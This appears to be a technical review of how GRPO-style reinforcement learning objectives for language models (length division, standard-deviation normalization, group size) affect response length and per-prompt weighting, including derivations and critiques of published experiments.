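*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several training rules and tracked the normalized difference in length between right and wrong answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two of the rules left wrong answers much longer than right ones: GRPO's averaging within each response and a method called DRPO. The GRPO result matches the direction the derivation predicts, but since DRPO also produced a large gap, the gap alone does not show that the length division caused it.

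### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Switching off half of the update is a more direct way to look for the source of long answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) did this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, $2\times2\times3+4$ is a solution for the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16. A response earned 0.1 for the right answer format and another 0.9 for a correct expression.

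Their main runs left out standard-deviation division. When they put it back for Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses lengthened faster and stayed longer. They then did two more runs with the division. One set all negative advantages to zero, so the model learned only from better-than-average responses, and the other set all positive advantages to zero. Response length in the positive-only run was similar to that in the run without the division, and length in the negative-only run was similar to that in the run with it. Pushing the model away from worse responses therefore caused the early growth.

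Park and colleagues' explanation involves the token that ends a response. Early in training the model almost never solves a puzzle, so the rewards in a group are all 0 or 0.1. Their standard deviation is at most 0.05, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by at least 20. (Park and colleagues mistakenly give 20 as the maximum.) A strong negative update lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the end token, which usually comes right after the closing answer tag. Once that probability is low enough, the model keeps writing after it has given its answer, so the extra text cannot be a sign of better reasoning.

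AdamW largely cancels a factor that applies to every group, so the factor of 20 may have taken effect by changing the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which AdamW does not cancel. These runs had a small KL penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation made the reward at least 20 times stronger relative to it. Park and colleagues saw the same lengthening in a Llama model.

The length division probably played no part in these results. Park and colleagues used the defaults of a 2025 version of verl for settings they do not list, and *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging over all tokens as verl's default. If Park and colleagues used that setting, responses can grow through negative updates even when long wrong answers don't get a smaller penalty per token.

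Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also used Countdown and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but replaced GRPO with a simpler procedure. They sampled five responses per puzzle, checked them, and raised the probability of the correct ones, lowered that of the incorrect ones, or did both with equal weights. They discarded groups whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

| Training | Accuracy on Countdown | Length of right answers | Length of wrong answers |
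|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.4% | slight rise | fell, then rose substantially |
| Right and wrong answers | 65.9% | slight rise | fell, then rose substantially |
| Right answers only | 53.6% | about constant | close to that of right answers |

(Training on wrong answers alone ended at 0% on Countdown, although the same procedure reached 76% on grade-school mathematics.)

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to giving every token an equal share of the advantage and then scaling by length. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the growth needs updates from wrong answers. Leaving those answers out removes the reduced per-token penalty on long wrong answers, but it also removes every other effect of negative updates, including the push against the end token. It also lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with training on both right and wrong answers.

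Selection may also affect the average length of wrong answers. As a model improves, it stops failing on easy puzzles, so more of its wrong answers come from hard ones, which may call for more attempts. The average can then rise even if the model's responses to each puzzle stay the same length. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the model trained on right answers also improved a great deal without its wrong answers getting longer. Comparing wrong answers to the same puzzles across the three runs would show how much selection contributes.

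### Averaging over responses or over tokens

DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens, instead of averaging within each response. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists Dr. GRPO separately because it divides by a constant, but within any one group the two rules weight responses in the same proportions.

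DAPO's divisor keeps a small part of the old bias, because a longer response increases the total token count that divides its own loss. In a group of 16 where the other 15 responses average 400 tokens, a wrong answer of 800 tokens gets a penalty per token about 10% lower than one of 100 tokens. Under GRPO's rule, the penalty per token would be 87.5% lower.

Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over tokens has a bias of its own. With $k$ right answers in a group of $G$, and $N$ tokens in total, they write the two objectives as

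$$J_{\text{token}}\propto\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\big(\bar T_+\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\bar\delta_-\big),\qquad J_{\text{response}}\propto\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\big(\bar\delta_+-\bar\delta_-\big).$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the mean lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms for each, without the advantage. The $\bar\delta$ averages are over tokens in the first formula and over responses in the second. If wrong answers are three times as long as right ones, token averaging gives them three times the total weight.

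The proposed remedy, Balanced Aggregation, averages over the tokens of right answers and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of responses it covers. The next table applies the three rules to an invented group of four responses, with advantages of +1 and −1. Weights are in thousandths.

| | Average within each response | Average over all tokens | Balanced Aggregation |
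|---|---|---|---|
| Each token, right answer of 100 | +2.50 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| Each token, right answer of 300 | +0.83 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| Each token, wrong answer of 400 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| Each token, wrong answer of 800 | −0.31 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| All tokens of right answers | +500 | +250 | +500 |
| All tokens of wrong answers | −500 | −750 | −500 |

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same criticism of the middle column and calls the surplus on the negative side a systematic negative bias. Whether it is a bias depends on the standard, and it is not one relative to the stated reward. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the correct gradient has more terms for a longer response. Dividing by a constant therefore gives exactly the gradient of the expected stated reward, up to scale. The surplus affects noise and stability more than the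 goal of training, because a few long wrong answers can dominate a single update.

Balanced Aggregation resembles Dr. GRPO, except that it replaces the group's mean reward with a baseline weighted by length. With 0/1 rewards, its weights are proportional to $r_i-b$, where $b$ is the share of the group's tokens that belong to right answers. In the example, $b=400/1600=0.25$, which gives +0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones, the same three-to-one ratio as in the table. The baseline hardly depends on any single response when the group is large, so it does almost no harm on average. In practice, it changes the noise and the relative weight of different groups.

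Huang and colleagues tested the three rules and kept everything else fixed, including standard-deviation division. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

| Training set and model | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
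|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

They conclude that averaging over tokens suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses vary more in length, and that averaging within responses suits Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers are longer than its right ones by a wider margin. The results fit this only loosely. Compared with averaging within responses, token averaging had higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, including one with Qwen3-1.7B, but lower final accuracy in three of the four, including one with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The clearer pattern is that runs with token averaging lost more accuracy late in training, as expected if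 long wrong answers make the updates less stable.

As further evidence, Huang and colleagues show that the loss stays far above zero under token averaging but close to zero under the other two rules. The arithmetic of the loss produces this difference whenever wrong answers are longer than right ones, so the loss curve confirms the gap in length but is not evidence that the gap did any damage.

### A different route to long answers in PPO

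Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a push on length from a part of PPO that GRPO does not have. PPO normally trains a value network, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. It then computes a separate advantage for each token by *generalized advantage estimation*:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

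Here $V(s_t)$ is the prediction after the tokens before position $t$, $r_t$ is zero except at the last token, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, often 0.95. If the predictions barely change while the model writes, the advantages depend almost entirely on $R$, the reward minus the last prediction. A token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of about $\lambda^k R$. With $\lambda=0.95$, this is 36% of $R$ for a token 20 places from the end and 0.6% for a token 100 places from the end.

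For a wrong answer, the penalty therefore falls on the last few dozen tokens, with the full penalty on the end token and almost none on the many earlier choices to keep writing. Training makes stopping less likely when the reward is lower than expected and more likely when it is higher, so wrong answers get longer and right answers get shorter. This imbalance occurs even without length division. At $\lambda=1$ every token gets the same $R$ and the imbalance disappears, but Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the value network then add up over the length of the response and make training unstable.

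Their own proof instead shows that the average loss of a response with $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to $-R/\big(T(1-\lambda)\big)$. With $R=-0.5$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.025 for 400, so they conclude that PPO favors the longer wrong answer. But the value of a policy-gradient loss does not reliably predict how training changes the model, and the factor $1/T$ comes from averaging over the response, which is the same length division. The weights on individual tokens support the conclusion better.

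To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, so the reward could not favour longer ones. The responses still grew longer during training, and the loss fell. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of $\lambda$ from that of the length division, which their formula for the loss also includes. The effect also depends on errors in the value network's predictions. If the network had learned to predict −0.5 for these problems, there would be no error to push the responses to grow longer.

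When GRPO was run on four unsolvable problems, every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty trained the model. The model's responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a short response builds up less penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, objecting that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger denominator. This is right about the value of the loss, since the sum of 400 equal terms divided by 400 is the same as the sum of 100 such terms divided by 100, but it doesn't hold for the average update. Suppose every response had an advantage of −1, as can happen in PPO. Without length division, the average update would be zero, because an equal push on all responses cancels. With length division, it is $-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, which makes responses longer.

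Their alternative explanation for GRPO concerns the end token: when a response has a negative advantage, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss. The same is true of every other token in the response, including those that continued it, so the theorem alone does not determine whether responses will get longer or shorter. The Countdown runs suggest that the end token can matter in practice. The two groups agree about correct answers. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the shorter of two correct answers is usually reinforced more strongly, and the ratio of lengths in their proof comes from the length division.

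### Growth without the division

Without the length division, the average update weights each response by $r-p$. For a given prompt, response lengths at which the model is right more often than its average become more common, and other lengths become rarer. Responses can still get longer, but the direct reason must be that longer answers to the same prompt are more often right.

This fits what Liu and colleagues saw. With Dr. GRPO, responses still grew longer early on, while the reward was rising, but most of the later growth disappeared. How much growth remains depends on how much a model gains by writing more, so no single percentage applies to every model. On Countdown, small models first learned to collect the 0.1 reward for format and stopped showing their work, which made their responses very short. In the successful runs, they later began to reason in writing again, and length and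 reward rose together. Those runs did not divide by the standard deviation and probably did not divide by length.

On other problems, training favors shorter responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four competition problems that their model solved 16% to 37.5% of the time, and with both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. They also report that wrong answers are generally longer. On MATH500, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. This gap does not show that writing less on a given problem would help, because the averages combine easy and hard problems, and a hard problem may lead to both a long answer and a wrong one.

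In a further experiment, Fatemi and colleagues did shorten the answers. They gave the same model more PPO training on eight mathematics problems and picked a checkpoint with short responses and reasonable accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, before and after | Mean tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2%, 81.0% | 4,842, 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 30.0% | 12,104, 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6%, 69.4% | 7,847, 2,936 |
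| MMLU-STEM | 40.6%, 53.1% | 2,597, 821 |

On the three mathematics benchmarks, the model's responses became 44% to 63% shorter, and its accuracy fell by one to three points. Most of the omitted text had contributed little to its scores.

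## Dividing by the standard deviation: deriving the objective GRPO follows

Dividing by length changes how much each response counts within its group. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales every advantage in the group by the same factor and so changes how much each prompt counts. With 0/1 rewards, this factor depends only on how many responses are correct, so we can calculate the effective objective exactly.

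### The arcsine objective

We start with the simplest case, in which the responses come from the current model, so every probability ratio equals one and clipping has no effect. There is no KL penalty or length division, and the group is so large that its mean reward equals the pass rate $p$.

A 0/1 reward equals its own square, so its variance is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The average update for a prompt is then

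$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

For a given prompt and model the denominator is a fixed number, and it comes out of the expectation. The baseline $p$ contributes nothing on average. What remains, $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]$, is the ordinary policy gradient $\nabla p$, so the average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

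To find the effective objective, one needs a function whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p \;=\; 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts rather than the average of $p$. Davis and Recht derived this in October 2025, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng arrived at the same function that month in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

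| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the reward | Weight on $\nabla p$, stated reward | Weight on $\nabla p$, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 10.05 |

A small improvement on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 counts five times as much as the same improvement on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. The weight is symmetric around 0.5, so prompts with pass rates of 0.01 and 0.99 both get a weight of 10.05. Under the stated reward, taking a prompt from 50% to 100% is worth fifty times as much as taking one from 1% to 2%, but on the arcsine scale it is worth only about 19 times as much.

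A prompt with a large weight can still get a small update, because $\nabla p$ tends to shrink as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses a toy model in which each prompt has a single parameter $z$ and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, so the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without dividing by the standard deviation and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. The division raises the update for a prompt at $p=0.01$ from 4% to 20% of the update for a prompt at $p=0.5$. In a language model, the size of $\nabla p$ also depends on the prompt and on parameters that prompts share, so it has to be measured.

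### What the derivation needs

The derivation depends most on the reward being either 0 or 1. The standard deviation is then a function of the mean, so the update divided by the standard deviation is still the gradient of some function. With three or more reward values, two settings of the model's parameters can have the same mean reward but different standard deviations, and the divided update is generally not the gradient of any function.

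Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, as some training code does, is not equivalent to applying a separate penalty. The two would be equivalent if the objective were linear in the reward, but the arcsine is not linear. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are right and their penalties differ by a few thousandths. A separate penalty would leave the reward part of the update at zero, but when the penalty is inside the reward, dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to advantages of ordinary size, and the prompt produces a full update that has nothing to do with correctness.

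Dividing by length also breaks the derivation, as do repeated updates on one batch once the probability ratios move away from one and clipping takes effect. The small constant $\varepsilon$ added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero is harmless at its usual size of about $10^{-6}$, but a large $\varepsilon$ would bring the effective objective back towards $p$.

### Groups of eight

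The weight of 10 assumes that GRPO divides by the true standard deviation. In practice it divides by an estimate from a handful of responses. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the right responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Each right response has the advantage $(1-k/G)/\hat\sigma$ and each wrong one $-(k/G)/\hat\sigma$. Adding up the terms gives

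$$g=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\hat\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\hat\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The update is a contrast between right and wrong responses, multiplied by $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without the division, the multiplier would be $\hat\sigma^2$. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, there is no contrast and so no update, with or without the division.

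Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, average this over the random samples. Given the number of right responses, the expected value of $\bar s_+$ is $\nabla p/p$ and that of $\bar s_-$ is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so the expected contrast is $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The exact average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=w_G(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)},$$

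where $k$ follows a binomial distribution with $G$ trials and success probability $p$. For $G=8$ and $p=0.5$, the average of $\sqrt{k(8-k)}$ is 3.711, and $3.711/(8\times0.25)=1.86$. For $p=0.01$ the average is 0.2066, and $0.2066/(8\times0.0099)=2.61$.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with no update | Weight, large groups | Relative to $p=0.5$ | Weight, $G=8$ | Relative to $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
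| 0.5 | 0.8% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 10.05 | 5.03 | 2.61 | 1.41 |

With eight responses, the extra weight on a very hard prompt shrinks from a factor of 5 to 1.4. With the 64 responses of the original GRPO run, the weight is 1.98 at $p = 0.5$ and 6.74 at $p = 0.01$, a factor of 3.4. With two or three responses, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only rescales the effective objective, which is otherwise exactly $p$.

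Without the division, the weight is $(G-1)/G$ at every pass rate, because the average of $k(G-k)$ is $G(G-1)p(1-p)$. This holds even for the hardest prompt, where 92% of the groups are all wrong and give no update, because the rare mixed groups make up for them. At a pass rate of 0.01, a mixed group nearly always has one right answer out of eight, which gives $\hat\sigma=0.33$ although the true value is 0.10. The undivided update is proportional to $\hat\sigma^2$, so this overestimate is just large enough to offset the groups that give no update. The divided update is proportional to $\hat\sigma$, so the overestimate only partly offsets them.

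In a mixed group of eight, the estimated standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division can therefore change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. The weight on $\nabla p$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}=2.65$, which is also the advantage of a single right answer among eight.

Bay and Yearick calculate the group size at which a prompt's weight reaches 95% of its large-group value: 11 responses at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05. They also estimate the effect on a real distribution of difficulty, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates over 64 attempts on the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. In their one-parameter model, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7% in the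 large-group limit. In a simulated run with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, so most of the distortion in the textbook formula is absent at this common group size.

To avoid wasted updates, some training systems, such as DAPO, discard groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draw new prompts until the batch is full. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the objective. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so filling the batch only makes the step larger, by the same factor for every prompt.

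### A bias that appears only in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, make a claim that sounds similar but concerns something else. They compare the estimated advantage $\hat A_i=r_i-k/G$ with the true one, $A_i=r_i-p$, and leave out the standard-deviation division for most of their analysis. Over all groups the average error is zero, because the average of $k/G$ is $p$. Among mixed groups it is

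$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_i-A_i\mid \text{mixed}\big]=p-\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

This error is negative when $p$ is below one half, zero at one half and positive above it. When a prompt is hard, keeping only mixed groups removes mostly all-wrong groups, so the remaining groups make the prompt look easier than it is. For $G=8$, the error is −0.076 at a pass rate of 0.1 and +0.076 at 0.9. When the pass rate is below 1/8, the advantage estimate is too low in every mixed group, because at least one of the eight answers must be right.

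Yang and colleagues conclude that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty, and that the model may therefore learn too little from hard prompts. Calculating the advantages for a pass rate of 0.1 and a group of eight helps show how large these effects are.

| | True advantage | Average estimate, mixed groups | Average estimate, all groups |
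|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

The right answer gets too little credit, by almost exactly the harmless factor $(G-1)/G=7/8$ that comes from using the plain group mean as the baseline. The wrong answer's penalty is too large in mixed groups and zero in all-wrong groups. Averaged over both kinds of group, its advantage is also 7/8 of the true one.

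Without the division, the average update is therefore $\tfrac78\nabla p$ at every level of difficulty, so it does not underweight hard prompts relative to the stated reward. Groups whose answers all receive the same reward contribute nothing, so the whole average comes from the mixed groups. At a pass rate of 0.01, only 7.7% of groups are mixed, and their average update is about $11\,\nabla p$.

One of their theorems does cover the division. When the pass rate is below $1/G$, the divided advantage of a right answer in mixed groups is on average smaller than its large-group value. At a pass rate of 0.01, the large-group value is $0.99/0.0995=9.95$, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65 because of the same finite-group ceiling. GRPO with small groups gives hard prompts too little weight relative to the arcsine objective, but too much relative to the stated reward.

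The paper's remedy adjusts the advantages using a running estimate of difficulty, so that hard prompts get a stronger signal. This improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. But the reweighting also changes the effective objective, and the improvement may come from that change, so it is not evidence that the conditional error was harmful.

"Biased" thus refers to different comparisons in this literature. Thrampoulidis and colleagues mean that GRPO's update is a biased estimator of $\nabla p$, which is true because on average it follows a different gradient. Liu and colleagues use "difficulty bias" to mean that the division gives questions unequal weight. Removing the division resolves both complaints, apart from the common factor $(G-1)/G$. The error that Yang and colleagues describe remains, because it comes from looking at mixed groups separately.

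### Whether the division is a fault

Liu and colleagues treated the division as one and dropped it from Dr. GRPO. Their argument is sound if the aim is the highest average pass rate on the training prompts, because the division makes the update follow a different quantity, which nobody chose on purpose. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. They add that a transformation's practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts, and that the best choice will depend on the context.

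Statisticians have used the arcsine since the 1930s as a *variance-stabilising* transformation. An estimate of a pass rate $p$ from $n$ attempts has variance $p(1-p)/n$, which changes with $p$. On the scale $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, the variance is close to $1/n$ unless $p is too near 0 or 1. In training, dividing by the standard deviation similarly makes the squared advantages in every mixed group average exactly one, so a group with an even split and a group with a single success enter the update on the same scale. Bay and Yearick describe the trade-off as equal scale in exchange for extra weight at the extremes.

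Their simulation illustrates the possible effect of the extra weight, using 6,000 one-parameter prompts trained for 150 steps, with groups of eight and starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math. The quarter of prompts with the lowest starting pass rates reached an average of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the division also at least doubles the size of every update, so part of the gap may come simply from faster learning. The simulation also treats prompts as independent, although in a language model learning one prompt can help or hurt performance on another.

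Ge and colleagues defend the division on different grounds. The safe step size for gradient ascent depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. In a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of the pass rate $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. Larger steps are therefore safe on very easy and very hard prompts, and dividing by the standard deviation produces them automatically. They also prove that GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same rule without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet because the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5.

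The proof assumes exact gradients and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with each other. It also compares two guarantees, and a better guarantee does not ensure faster training. In the experiments, the condition already held during the first 100 steps, when the methods performed equally well. The link to curvature does have some direct support. The Fisher information, a common stand-in for curvature, correlated with reward variance (0.41) when both came from the same checkpoint, but not when they came from different checkpoints.

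To test the division, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems from the benchmark GSM8K, using groups of eight and three random seeds. One version divided by each group's standard deviation, another divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and a third did not divide. All three used the learning rate that worked best without division, which if anything favoured the third version.

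| Accuracy after 500 steps | GSM8K, easy part | GSM8K, hard part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each group | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| No division | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation does not reweight prompts within a batch, so the gap between the first two rows better measures what reweighting adds. This gap is 1.1 to 2.6 points, a little over half of the total gain. The standard deviations across seeds range from 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the evidence is suggestive for a single column and more convincing for all three together.

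The advantage did not appear in a second setting. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 256 problems, 68% of which it could solve at the start, again with three seeds. Late in training, its accuracy on those problems was 85.9% when dividing by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's and 86.1% with no division, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Ge and colleagues explain that few prompts still gave mixed groups, and those were similar in difficulty, so there was little to reweight. In another 7B run on harder problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about 6 points higher than no division on AMC, a small competition benchmark, but that comparison had only one seed.

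The same paper proposes a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the adaptive step without changing the objective. It picks prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation and then divides by it. In theory the two factors cancel, and the average update again follows $\nabla p$. In practice they cancel poorly for groups of eight, because the standard deviation estimates are inaccurate. By the exact formula, a prompt with $p = 0.01$ gets about 8% of the weight of a prompt with $p = 0.5$. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the 7B experiment, one point more than the undivided rule. This small lead probably comes from drawing fewer samples for prompts that give no update, and it is weak evidence about which objective is better.

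A more pointed test comes from Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, who object to only one side of GRPO's weighting, the extra weight on prompts that the model has nearly solved. They note that a weight that grows without limit does not by itself prove waste, since $\nabla p$ may vanish at the same time. Their measurements, however, found 36.4% of GRPO's gradient budget on GSM8K going to prompts with pass rates of at least 0.9. Their alternative gives each response in a group a share proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$ and uses $G$ times that share, minus one, as the advantage. For small $\tau$, the weight on $\nabla p$ is close to

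$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}.$$

With $G=8$, this weight is 6.79 at a pass rate of 0.01, 1.98 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 0.99. Nearly solved prompts get half the weight of medium ones, whereas GRPO gives them 1.4 times the weight of medium ones. Very hard prompts get 3.4 times the weight of medium ones, so for these prompts the new rule departs further from the stated reward than GRPO does.

With the same model, data and correctness reward, the change raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.8% on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 58.1% on Countdown and from 50.9% to 51.8% on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems. These small gains give some support to the complaint about nearly solved prompts, but not to the view that the best rule is the one that follows the stated reward most closely. The gains were larger when a rough text-similarity score replaced the correctness check, reaching 7.0 points on GSM8K. But the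 arcsine formula does not describe what GRPO does in those runs, because the similarity score takes many values between 0 and 1.

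## Measuring gradients by difficulty and length

The arcsine weight gives only one factor of a prompt's average update. Researchers have to measure the other, $\nabla p$.

To measure how gradients vary with difficulty or length, researchers sample responses from one frozen checkpoint. They sort the prompts into bins by pass rate, or the responses into bins by length, and compute each bin's gradient without applying it. Let $g_b$ be the part of the full gradient $g$ that comes from bin $b$.

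The *size* $\|g_b\|$ measures how far the bin alone would move the parameters. The sizes do not add up to the size of the full gradient $g$, because gradients from different bins can partly cancel. A bin's share of the full gradient is $g_b\cdot g/\|g\|^2$, which sums to one over all bins and is negative when the bin's gradient points against the full gradient.

Researchers compare the directions of two gradients by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their sizes. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A small step along one bin's gradient raises another bin's objective in proportion to the two gradients' dot product, so when the gradients are similar, training on one bin helps the other.

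The *variance* measures how much the estimate would change with a fresh sample of responses, and it distorts the other two measurements. If the true gradient is $\mu$, a single response's gradient has variance $V$, and the estimate $\hat g$ averages $K$ responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|\mu\|^2+\frac{V}{K}.$$

With $\|\mu\|=1$ and $V=100$, the measured size is about 1.4 with 100 responses and 3.3 with 10. A bin with few responses can therefore seem to have a large gradient just because the estimate is noisy.

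### Larger gradients on easy prompts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on easier problems produced larger gradient norms. After training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, they dropped the problems that the trained model never solved, split the rest into subsets by its accuracy on them, and trained a separate model on each subset. They argue that easy problems dominate the gradient at the expense of hard ones.

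The design supports only part of this. The norms come from separate runs, so they do not show how much each bin contributes to an update in mixed training. The problems were also sorted by accuracy after training, so a problem's place in an easy subset partly reflects how quickly the model learned it. Each configuration was run only once.

Still, the finding seems to contradict the arcsine formula, which gives very hard prompts extra weight. The two are compatible because the weight multiplies $\nabla p$, which is usually small for such prompts. If $d$ is the expected contrast between right and wrong responses, $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, the size of GRPO's average update for large groups is

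$$\frac{\|\nabla p\|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\|d\|.$$

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Despite the larger weight, the update shrinks as a prompt gets harder unless $d$ grows quickly enough to compensate.

The next table applies this to groups of eight in the one-parameter model from the previous section, where $\|d\|=1$. (A mixed group contains both right and wrong responses.)

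| Pass rate | Groups with no update | Weight on $\nabla p$ | Size of $\nabla p$ | Average update, all groups | Average update, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.86 | 0.250 | 0.464 | 0.468 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 2.33 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 2.61 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.334 |

The hardest prompt has the largest weight, but its average update is only 6% of the update at a pass rate of 0.5. Most of the difference comes from groups with no update, since the figure is 71% when only mixed groups are counted. The weight already averages over the groups with no update, so discounting it for them again would count them twice.

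Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured two of these effects in real runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B and groups of eight. When a prompt from their hardest class produced an update, the factor $1/\hat\sigma$ averaged 2.84, compared with 2.43 for easy prompts, so dividing by the standard deviation favoured the hard prompts by 17%. But each hard prompt contributed to an average of only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for each easy prompt.

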